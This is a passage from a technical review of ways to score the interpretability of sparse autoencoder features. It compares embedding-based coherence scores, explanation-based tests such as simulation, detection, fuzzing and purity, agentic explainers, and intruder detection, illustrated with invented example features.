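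The original neurons' scores barely differ from one another, which points to a weakness in the comparison the score was meant for. Pach and colleagues conclude that SAE features are much more monosemantic than the neurons they replace. For the last layer, SAE features average between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the SAE, against 0.01 for the neurons. But a neuron's activation is rarely at its minimum, so the rescaling gives a middling weight to thousands of images unrelated to what the neuron responds to. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed parrots would still score about 0.01. SAE features avoid this problem because they are exactly zero on most images. The conclusion may well be right, since people who compared sets of top images mostly agreed with the score, but some of the gap reflects sparsity itself.

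Weak activations can affect an SAE feature's score too. Suppose a feature fires at full strength on 50 parrots and at a tenth of that on 1,000 unrelated images. Pairs of parrots make up only 11% of the total weight. If those pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0.05, the score is 0.14. Whether that is too low depends on whether the weak activations have any effect in the model, which the score doesn't measure.

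If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the cosine similarity between them, which is close to 1 when they are near-duplicates. Such pairs may explain why the highest feature score in each of the widest SAEs is 1.00.

The score also favours narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. This design divides the features into nested groups and requires the first, smallest group to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages it to learn broad concepts. Average scores rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A feature that fired on all plants and nothing else would match a single concept exactly, but it would score poorly because plants as different as a moss and a palm tree don't look much alike.

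### Comparing activating with non-activating examples

A feature can be scored by checking whether its activating examples resemble one another more than they resemble other inputs. The idea comes from experiments with people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit in a vision network and nine that barely activate it. Participants then had to pick which of two new images also strongly activates the unit, and the unit's score is the share of correct answers. The researchers published more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units in nine models, partly so that others could develop an automatic version.

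In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. Their program compares both new images with the nine strongly activating ones and picks the image with the single closest match. They tried three measures: average colour, class label, and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes two images through a network trained to classify images, measures the distance between its internal responses at several layers, and combines the distances using learned weights.

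Only the closest match counts, so a unit that responds to two unrelated things can do very well. A photograph of a pickle has to resemble just one of the nine reference images. Klindt and colleagues also found that accuracy was often at its maximum, so it was not very informative. They kept the two-choice test as a check and scored units by the average similarity of their top five images, which they call the Interpretability Index. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) applied a later automatic measure, the Machine Interpretability Score, to more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

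Paulo and Belrose adapted the two-choice test to text and called the result example embedding scoring. Each round uses a set of activating examples, an equally large set of non-activating examples, and two further examples as queries, one activating (q⁺) and one not (q⁻). For each query, they compute how much closer it is to its own class than to the other:

Δ⁺ = average cos(q⁺, activating) − average cos(q⁺, non-activating)

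Δ⁻ = average cos(q⁻, non-activating) − average cos(q⁻, activating)

Many rounds with different examples produce many values of each, and the feature's score is an AUROC computed from them. Paulo and Belrose don't explain this last step in detail. Presumably, the sign of Δ⁻ is reversed so that both numbers measure how much closer a query is to the activating examples. The AUROC then compares the activating queries with the non-activating ones.

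For the Tuesday-and-pickle feature, one of the ten examples is the query and the other nine are the activating set. We assume that non-activating texts have a cosine of 0.1 with everything. A Tuesday query is compared with four other Tuesday examples and five pickle examples, so its Δ⁺ is (4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.1)/9 − 0.1, or 0.27. Pickle queries get the same value, and non-activating queries get 0. Every activating query therefore scores higher than every non-activating one, and the AUROC is 1. "Bank" and the weekday feature also get an AUROC of 1, with margins of 0.32 and 0.50.

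Real cosines are noisy, so larger margins would matter somewhat. But this score mostly measures whether a feature's examples stand out from random text, and examples about Tuesdays and pickles clearly do. A feature like this would fail only if it had so many unrelated meanings that a typical query shared its meaning with very few other examples. The same leniency would help the broad plant feature, because plants only need to be slightly more similar to one another than to photographs of anything else. The contrastive form is therefore fairer to broad concepts but worse at catching polysemantic features.

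Paulo and Belrose draw all the activating examples for a round from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so they can score strong and weak activations separately. The strong ones are easier to tell from random text. They also tried to distinguish examples from two different parts of the range, instead of activating from non-activating text. Neighbouring parts were hard to tell apart, and the AUROC reached only about 0.7 for distant ones.

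### Whole texts or marked tokens

A text feature fires on particular tokens, but an embedding model normally produces one vector for an entire passage, so the score can reflect the passages' topics instead of what the feature responds to. A feature that fires on "not" might get a low score because its examples come from recipes, contracts and football reports, whose embeddings have little in common. A feature that fires on commas would get a high score if its examples all happened to come from legal documents, even though the feature has nothing to do with law.

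Embedding only the token on which the feature fires leads to the opposite problem. All ten " bank" examples then have the same vector, so every cosine is 1, and so is the average. The Tuesday-and-pickle feature rises from 0.37 to 0.50 for the same reason, if the two words still have a cosine of 0.1. If the eight day tokens still have cosines of 0.6, the weekday feature stays at 0.60 and falls behind "bank". The "bank" feature can therefore be the best of the three or mediocre, depending on how much context the embedding model receives. Scoring isolated tokens assumes that a feature can stand for a word rather than a meaning.

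When the examples are images, Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the neuron's activation and crop out the parts that contribute less than 1% of the maximum. Pach and colleagues embed the full image and argue that images, unlike words, don't need surrounding context to be understood. That is true, but a full image may contain many things that the feature ignores.

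The equivalent for text is to keep the passage and mark the active tokens, which Paulo and Belrose do with double angle brackets. Off-the-shelf embedding models performed poorly at this, perhaps because they didn't know what the brackets meant. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one, a 400-million-parameter model called stella_en_400M_v5:

1. They took features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a network component's output from its input, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m.
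2. They kept those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, the two tests of written explanations, until they had about 300.
3. For each of these features they built 100 sets, each with nine activating examples, nine non-activating ones, and a query of each kind.
4. They trained the embedding model to place a query closer to an example of its own class than to the other texts in the same training batch.

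The training objective differs slightly from the scoring task, but training on it still changed the results a great deal. On about a hundred features from another model, the correlation with fuzzing scores rose from 0.50 to 0.87, while the correlation with detection scores fell from 0.60 to 0.52. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to use the brackets, since fuzzing tests marked tokens rather than whole texts, as detection does. Agreement with human judgments also improved.

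Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable even if its pattern is hard to put into words, but every feature in the training set had already done well on two tests of written explanations. This selection would tend to exclude features that are coherent but hard to describe, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to undervalue them. There is no sign that it simply memorized its training features. The correlation with fuzzing was 0.90 on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a much larger and unrelated model, compared with 0.84 on a second transcoder for the same layer that supplied the training features.

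### The embedding model's baseline, and doing without one

Embedding models differ in how widely they spread their vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between embeddings of images from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. The average was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, whose vectors cluster around a common direction (called anisotropy). MonoSemanticity scores were likewise lowest with DINOv3 embeddings and highest with CLIP embeddings, whichever model's features were being scored.

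The same thing happens in Pach and colleagues' results. The features of one SAE average 0.23 when DINOv2 supplies the embeddings and 0.62 when a version of CLIP does. The original neurons, which sit close to the baseline, average 0.01 and 0.48. One can express each score as a share of the distance between the baseline and 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This correction changes 0.23 and 0.62 to 0.22 and 0.27, so most of the difference came from the embedding models. Example embedding scoring doesn't need it, because adding a constant to every cosine leaves Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ unchanged.

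Rescaling doesn't help if the embedding model doesn't represent the relevant concept. A model trained on everyday photographs might place all pictures of skin lesions close together, and then every feature of a skin-cancer classifier would look coherent. Dreyer and colleagues studied such a classifier, and one of the embedding models they used was specialized in skin lesions.

Filus and Pokuciński avoid outside embeddings altogether. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training data. The similarity of two images with feature sets A and B follows a formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky:

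T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A∖B| + β|B∖A|)

The first term counts the features active on both images, and the other two count those active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the result is the number of shared features divided by the number active on at least one of the images. Two images with ten active features each, five of them shared, have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. A feature's score is the average over up to 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images on which it is active. The reasoning is that a feature for bird wings will usually be active alongside features for beaks and feathers, whereas the features active alongside a polysemantic feature will vary more from image to image.

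The score ranks features much as the MonoSemanticity score does when both the features and the embeddings come from DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's anisotropy. But raising every cosine by the same amount would not change the ranking, so inflated scores can't be the whole explanation.

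The Tversky score looks better in some cases. One DINOv3 feature fires on islands and musical instruments, and another fires on animals, textures, boats and food. Both have MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3, with the second, more mixed feature scoring slightly higher. The Tversky score ranks the first feature higher, at 0.12 compared with 0.05.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether SAEs with higher average scores allow more precise interventions. They trained a classifier on each SAE's features, removed the feature most relevant to a given class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Across the 18 SAEs for CLIP, the drop correlated at 0.78 with the Tversky score and 0.72 with the MonoSemanticity score. The MonoSemanticity score had the higher correlation for DINOv3 (0.88 against 0.84) and BLIP2 (0.82 against 0.72). With 18 SAEs in each group, these differences are too small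 to favour either score.

The Tversky score has a minimum above zero because any two images in the comparison share at least the feature under evaluation. If ten features are active on each image, the minimum is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features, it is 1/127, or about 0.008. This favors sparser SAEs and may partly explain why some of the sparsest ones in the study scored highest. The width of the SAE could also affect the score. If a wider SAE splits "beak" into five features for different kinds of beak, two pictures of birds will have fewer features in common, which lowers the score of a "wing" feature even though that feature is no worse.

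The score is still an average over pairs, so, like an average cosine, it can hide two tight clusters. And because each feature's score depends on the other features, a group of meaningless features that always fire together would score highly. As a safeguard, Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the images that activate a feature vary in the original model's internal representation, which amounts to using an embedding after all.

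## Scoring a feature by how well a written explanation predicts it

An explanation score measures how well a short written description predicts where a feature fires. An explainer writes the description from some of the feature's activating examples, and a scorer uses it to predict the feature's activations on other texts. Most published scores for SAE features come from some version of this process, which also gives people a readable description of the feature.

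Paulo and colleagues built a typical pipeline. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and, for each feature, show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and the activation strengths follow in parentheses. They prompt the explainer for a concise description of what the examples have in common. Features that depend on a longer passage will probably get bad descriptions, because the explainer doesn't see enough context.

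### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the approach at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their scorer, called a simulator, reads a description and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones s:

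r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The invented weekday feature covers only Monday and Tuesday. Suppose that in the text "See you on Tuesday or Wednesday", it fires only on "Tuesday", with strength 10. A simulator given the description "days of the week" might predict 10 for both days and 0 for the other four tokens, which gives a correlation of 0.63 between the predicted and actual strengths.

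Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the gold standard of the two. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the real activations for producing the model's output, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation.

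The results were poor. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. The high scores were also too generous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained and found their descriptions far from faithful when read as predictions.

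One reason is that simulation penalizes broad descriptions too little. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall (it covers the activating texts) but low precision (it also covers many others). "Stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall. Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Nearly every "stop" in the top-activating texts follows "don't" or "won't", and few random texts contain the word, so the broad description scores well.

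### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a description mainly has to predict whether the feature fires, rather than how strongly. Their two main tests therefore use yes-or-no questions.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five shuffled texts, then answers 1 for each text that fits and 0 for each that doesn't, without having to say where the feature fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer says whether every marked token fits the description. The marked tokens activate the feature in correct examples but not in incorrect ones. The main experiments used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both.

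A description can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose, and the explainer writes "the word 'the'". Fuzzing is easy because the correct marks are all on "the" and the incorrect ones are on other words. But if 80% of the non-activating texts also contain "the", the scorer will wrongly accept them in detection, and the balanced accuracy is 0.6. If the description is instead "mathematical prose", detection is easy because few random texts are mathematical. In fuzzing, if the incorrect marks are on other tokens in mathematical texts, the scorer can't tell them from the correct ones, and the score is near 0.5. High fuzzing with low detection therefore suggests that the description has the right tokens but the wrong context, and low fuzzing with high detection suggests the right context but the wrong tokens.

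Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The explainer had described the feature as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", used in a formal or descriptive tone. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence about software, the scorer correctly accepted the marks. Without marks, it rejected the same kind of sentence and accepted others whose verbs didn't activate the feature.

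Fuzzing can also be much easier than simulation. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator has to work out which parts of the address activate the feature, while a fuzzing scorer only has to recognize that the marked text is a web address. Some fuzzing sets require even less, since a rule that only checks whether the middle token is marked beats the language-model scorers in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026).

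### Surprisal, embedding and intervention

Paulo and colleagues introduced three further tests. Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to predict text. A good description should make activating texts easier to predict, so the test compares the probability of each text x after the real description z with its probability after a dummy description, "Various unrelated sentences":

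information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | dummy)

The score is the AUROC of this value.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small embedding model turns the description and the texts into vectors, and the score is the AUROC of the cosine similarities between the description and each text. The embedding scores in the previous section compare examples with one another, so they can be high for a coherent feature that nobody has described, whereas a high score here requires a good description.

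Intervention scoring tests what the feature does to the output. The subject model, the one that contains the feature, continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature boosted. A scorer then estimates how probable the description z is, given each continuation:

S = average log p(z | boosted text) − average log p(z | normal text)

If boosting a feature makes the model write about fruit, the description "fruit" becomes more probable and the intervention score S is positive. A very strong boost can make any feature look interpretable, because the model repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the boost for each feature until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. Trained SAE features scored higher than those of a randomly initialized SAE. Intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores,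 so some features that seem to have no good description can be described by their effect on the model's output.

Costs differ enormously. The estimates below are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every test except embedding.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 |
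| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | about $50 |

The cheaper kind of simulation needs the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer would cost about $219,000.

The tests that take less compute than simulation also measure somewhat different things. Across 800 descriptions, simulation had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection, 0.28 with embedding and 0.15 with surprisal. Embedding and surprisal correlated at 0.79 with each other. Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right tokens, while the other tests depend more on recognizing the right kind of text.

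### Ten activating texts and ten others

The three invented features show which descriptions score well under detection. Each feature has ten activating and ten non-activating texts, and the hypothetical scorer applies every description literally and makes no mistakes. Two of the weekday feature's non-activating texts mention Wednesday.

| Invented feature | Description | Activating texts right | Non-activating texts right | Balanced accuracy |
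|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | "the word bank" | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| "Tuesday-and-pickle" | "Tuesday" | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| "Tuesday-and-pickle" | "Tuesday or pickle" | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| "Weekday" | "days of the week" | 10 | 8 | 0.9 |
| "Weekday" | "Monday or Tuesday" | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The polysemantic feature gets a perfect score when the explainer joins its meanings with "or", but "days of the week", the description most people would give for the weekday feature, loses a tenth of a point.

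The 0.75 for "Tuesday" depends on the mix of examples, so it isn't a reliable warning. If nine of the ten activating texts contained "Tuesday" and one contained "pickle", the same description would score 0.95. The 0.9 for "days of the week" depends on the non-activating texts. If only one random text in 200 mentions a day from Wednesday to Sunday, the expected score is 0.9975, so a description that covers seven days instead of two loses almost nothing.

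Tests that draw all their texts at random have a worse problem, because a rare feature may not fire on any of the texts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Twenty random texts of 32 tokens each have about a 94% chance of containing neither, in which case the explanations "Socrates", "Los Angeles" and "purple elephants" would all predict the results perfectly.

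One remedy for the "or" problem is to forbid lists. Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the explainer not to list possible interpretations. That stops some lists, but an explainer that can't write "Tuesday or pickle" may write "common nouns" instead, and then the low score looks like the result of a bad explanation of a good feature. The scoring doesn't change, so any list that gets through still earns full marks. A separate check on coherence could help. Before training on existing descriptions, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model score how coherent the pattern shared by a feature's examples is, how specific the description is and how consistently the examples support it. Such a judge could accept "Monday or Tuesday" and reject "Tuesday or pickle", but another language model would then be deciding what counts as one concept.

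Others accept lists on principle. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, allow a feature to encode entirely unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them. That is a defensible standard for descriptions, but a score based on it doesn't measure whether a feature is monosemantic. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out how any valid measure of polysemanticity should change as an SAE becomes sparser or reconstructs its input more accurately, and check existing measures against that. No widely used measure clearly passed, and scores from language-model explanations did worse than far simpler measures. The check is indirect, because nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, but the result is what one would expect from a score that doesn't penalize lists.

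### Purity

Detection takes the feature's activity as the truth and asks whether the description predicts it. Purity, one of the four measures in *FADE*, works the other way round. An evaluating model reads ordinary texts and rates how clearly each expresses the described concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. After discarding the 1s, Puri and colleagues rank the remaining texts by the feature's activation and compute the average precision:

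AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

The sum runs over every possible activation threshold. At threshold j, recall rⱼ is the share of the concept's texts whose activations reach the threshold, and precision pⱼ is the share of texts reaching the threshold that express the concept. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations are all on texts that express the described concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), in which explainers write in a structured language instead of free text, uses the same measure.

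With the description "Tuesday", the ten activating texts among the twenty for the Tuesday-and-pickle feature tie at the top. They include every Tuesday text, so recall is 1, but only half of them are about Tuesday, so precision is 0.5. The purity is 0.5, a clearer sign of a poor description than the 0.75 from detection. "Tuesday or pickle" gets 1.0 again. For the weekday feature, "days of the week" now covers twelve texts, ten of which activate the feature. The top threshold contributes 10/12 × 1, and the lowest, which includes all twenty texts, adds 2/12 × 12/20, for a purity of 0.93.

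Simulation can miss this problem. Puri and colleagues looked at published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found many with high simulation scores and low purity. When they kept only the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores, average purity fell.

### Comparing the descriptions of different features

All the scores so far measure each description on its own, so many features can share one perfect description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns".

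That number overstates the problem, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and different layers would be expected to each have a feature for plural nouns. A stronger example is the label "she", which covers ten features in a single place in one model. The label would get a high detection score for all ten, even if each feature responds to a different use of the word.

McCann proposes testing whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For a feature f and a neighbour g that often fires on the same texts, the scorer compares a text on which only f fires with a text on which only g fires. The discrimination score is the share of such pairs in which the scorer picks f's text as the better match for the description. For two features that both fire on plural nouns, the description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5. The test is hard to pass, and Paulo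 and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large share of descriptions couldn't distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real descriptions.

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, compare features without using a scorer at all. (SFAL is short for Semantic-Functional Alignment Score.) They assume that features with similar descriptions should tend to fire together. The method has four steps:

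1. Embed every feature's description, and list the features whose descriptions are most similar to that of feature i.
2. Split a large body of text into chunks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, count the chunks in which both fire (m₁₁), only one fires (m₁₀ and m₀₁) or neither fires (m₀₀).
3. Compute the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no data, and list the features with the highest phi for feature i: φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)).
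4. Measure how well the two lists agree, using normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top.

If two features each fire in 20 of 1,000 chunks and share 10 of them, φ is 0.49. In the simplest form of NDCG, a match at rank k is worth 1/log₂(k + 1), and the score is the total divided by the best possible total. With lists of three, matches at ranks 1 and 3 give 0.70, and matches at ranks 2 and 3 give 0.53.

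The SFAL experiments took two hours on one GPU, while fuzzing scores for the Gemma features in the same study cost about $100 in fees. SFAL never checks a description against a text, yet it agreed with expert ratings better than fuzzing did for Gemma 2 9B and only slightly less well for Llama 3.1 8B. Its assumption that features that fire together have similar meanings does not always hold. Mercorio and colleagues point out that features for a verb and its object can fire together without being similar in meaning. A feature's score also depends on its neighbours' descriptions, so a good description can score badly if the explainer described the neighbours wrongly.

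### Explainer, scorer or feature?

The worked example assumed a perfect scorer. In practice, a low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the scorer misapplied a good description, or that the feature has no pattern to describe. The usual way to separate these causes is to change the explainer, the scorer, or the feature and keep the other two fixed.

Changing the explainer can change the score a lot. When Puri and colleagues had six models describe the same SAE features, average purity was 0.35 with the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.73 with GPT-4o. The gains shrink as explainers get better, though. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 for descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same as for descriptions written by a person. The remaining error could still come from the explanations rather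 than the features, because all of these explainers worked from short activating examples and could have missed the same things.

The choice of scorer matters about as much on fuzzing. The median score for the same descriptions was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with either of the larger models. Claude did better than Llama 70B on simulation, which is a harder task (0.33 against 0.29).

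Changing the features while keeping both models fixed gives the best evidence that some features really are worse. Individual neurons in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.62 on fuzzing, against 0.76 for SAE features. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 could explain. In one layer, these averaged 0.72 on simulation, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The search optimized the simulation score itself, which exaggerates the gap, but GPT-4 could clearly write and apply good descriptions when a direction had a pattern to describe.

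It is hard to tell from these averages why a particular feature scored badly. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the scorer fixed and compared descriptions by two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, the correlation was 0.85 for detection, 0.44 for simulation, 0.29 for purity and 0.13 for fuzzing. A feature's fuzzing score is therefore a very poor predictor of its score with a different explainer. Scores also vary between runs of the same pipeline.

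*FADE* diagnoses individual features by comparing their scores on several measures. Besides purity, it measures clarity, for which the evaluating model writes new texts from the description and checks whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. A third measure, responsiveness, uses the same formula as clarity, |2 × AUROC − 1|, but applies it to existing texts that the evaluating model has rated. Puri and colleagues found a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", which the explainer had described as "belt". Clarity was low because new texts about belts didn't activate the feature, but purity and responsiveness were high because the description was close enough for the evaluating model to recognize the idiom in existing texts. In this case, the low clarity was due to a faulty description. When clarity is high and purity is low, the description is right about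 one thing that activates the feature, but something else activates it too. The description "Tuesday" would produce this pattern for the Tuesday-and-pickle feature.

Another way to check an explainer is to compare it with one that uses different evidence. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe a feature from its direction alone. They add the direction to a model's internal activity while it reads a fixed prompt, and the model writes a description without seeing any examples. In the best setting, a judge found that 56% of these descriptions agreed with those on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. This test used a broad sample of held-out features with high-quality descriptions. As Meng and colleagues note, agreement doesn't show that either description is correct. The model also learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions, so it could share their faults.

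### Explainers that run experiments

Many recent explainers are agents, language models that choose their own next steps and use tools. An agent can write new texts, run them through the subject model and revise its description when the feature doesn't respond as expected, rather than writing one description from a fixed set of examples. This should remove some of the errors caused by the explainer.

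*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four competing descriptions of each feature. After each test, an agent accepts a description, rejects it, refines it or tries a different test. Neuronpedia described one feature as firing on English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". If the agent accepts several descriptions that don't overlap, it reports the feature as polysemantic. This handles the Tuesday-and-pickle feature much better than joining the two words with "or".

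In the last tested layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, texts written from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature 67% of the time, compared with 12% for texts written from Neuronpedia's. SAGE's descriptions also predicted activations on existing texts more accurately, but the gain was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.68, and in some layers of other models there was almost none. Each layer's result is based on only ten features. Still, a smaller gain on existing texts makes sense, because they rarely contain the near misses that show a description is too broad.

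Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each description on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. They rank the competing descriptions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and flag a feature as polysemantic if clearly different descriptions do about equally well. One flagged feature had "coding snippets and equations" and a description about medical research close together at the top. (A tie can also mean that every description is bad.)

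They also report that a refined description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent had up to four rounds of refinement, so the original was often compared with four others. If all five were equally good, one of the refined descriptions would come first 80% of the time.

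Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that deliberately looks for near misses. From each description, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and boundary texts, which are close in meaning but fall outside the description. The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Act is the share of the first set that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the boundary texts that doesn't. Suppose the description of the weekday feature is "days of the week", and the model writes one text for each day. Only Monday and Tuesday activate the feature, so Act is 2/7. Even if every boundary text behaves as predicted, the input score is only 0.44. The other invented descriptions all get 1.0 if none of their boundary texts happens to activate the feature:

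| Description | Detection | Purity | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word bank" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Tuesday" (for Tuesday-and-pickle) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Tuesday or pickle" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "days of the week" | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| "Monday or Tuesday" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The description that is too broad gets a low input score, but "Tuesday" gets a perfect one even though it leaves out half of what the feature does. Nothing in the word "Tuesday" would lead a model to write a test containing "pickle". Texts written from a description can show that it covers too much, but finding what it omits requires real activating examples, so the two kinds of test work best together. Neither test lowers the score of the full description, "Tuesday or pickle".

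DAFI averaged 91.4% on the input score for 100 features, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. The comparison gives DAFI an advantage because it uses the input score as feedback when revising its descriptions. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, roughly 45 times as many as detection scoring, so it suits a few important features better than a whole SAE. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on a smaller sample, using 13.3 million tokens per feature.

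DAFI also generates a description of what the feature does to the model's output, and a third that connects the input and output descriptions. A feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable input and output descriptions, the two had different meanings in 70.7% of cases. An input description of such a feature can get a perfect detection score without mentioning what the feature makes the model write.

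## Asking a model to find the odd example or rate the set directly

An explanation score depends partly on choices unrelated to the feature, such as how many examples the explainer sees and whether it writes a phrase or a paragraph. It can also be too low for a feature whose pattern is easy to recognize but hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose count such features as interpretable. Some researchers therefore skip the description and have a language model judge the examples directly.

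### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose adapted intruder detection from a test for topic models, which are programs that group words that tend to occur in the same documents. In 2009, Chang and colleagues showed people several words from one topic along with one word that didn't belong. The list might be "apple", "pear", "senator" and "plum", and if people reliably pick "senator", the topic makes sense to them. Paulo and Belrose use passages instead of words, because many features fire on more than one token in a passage. Each round has four steps:

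1. Draw four activating examples of 32 tokens each, all from the same tenth of the feature's activation range.
2. Add an intruder of the same length, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
3. Put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires. In the intruder, mark random tokens instead, as many as the activating examples have on average, rounded down.
4. Show the judge the five passages as a numbered list, after a few worked examples with made-up text, and ask for the number of the intruder.

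The score is the share of rounds the judge gets right, averaged over the ten parts of the activation range. Random guessing would score about 20%. In the comparisons with people, language models judged 50 or 100 rounds per feature. With 100 rounds, the standard error of a score near 75% is about four percentage points.

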